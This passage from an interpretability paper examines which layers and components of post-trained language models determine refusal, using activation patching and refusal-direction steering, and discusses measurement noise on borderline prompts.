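Such a peak is weak evidence that the late layers determine whether the model refuses. The last layer's activation at the final position determines the next-token prediction, so replacing it with the activation from the harmless prompt must reproduce that prompt's prediction, whatever behaviour is being studied. Refusal may be determined in an earlier layer, with the later ones only carrying the result forward. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that harmfulness is already encoded in pretraining because they found positive effects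 at the first layer. But they report patching only for the post-trained versions, and the harmful and harmless prompts contain different words, which could itself produce effects at the first layer.

In Gemma trained with reasoning, adding the refusal direction in layers 22 to 26, where it was strongest, cut harmful answers by 18.8 points. Adding it in the layers with the largest patching effects, most of them later, cut harmful answers by only 5.8 points. In Qwen3 after SFT, the corresponding reductions were 28.2 and 10.8 points. This suggests that the middle layers influence refusal more than the patching peak implies, at least when later layers can still act on the change.

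The components with the largest effect on refusal varied by model family and training method. In Llama after SFT, the largest effect came from one head in a late attention layer, which suppressed refusal. After SFT with reasoning, it came from a feed-forward block, which processes each token position separately, and this block promoted refusal. Feed-forward blocks dominated in Qwen3 under all three methods. In Gemma, SFT and ORPO spread the effect over many components, but repeated resampling of the prompts ranked them in only loosely similar orders (correlations of 0.45 and 0.39), so the rank of any single component is not very reliable.

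Between two runs of Gemma's ORPO version, 18 of 256 harmless prompts changed from refusal to compliance, even with greedy decoding and the same settings. Prompts this close to the refusal boundary are also the hardest to study by patching. If D is 6 on an overtly harmful request and −4 on its harmless partner, a measurement error of 0.5 logits changes the patching effect by 0.05. If D is −3 on a borderline request and still −4 on the partner, the same error changes the effect by 0.5. Patching results averaged over clearly harmful requests may therefore be stable without showing which layers determine whether the model refuses a borderline one.
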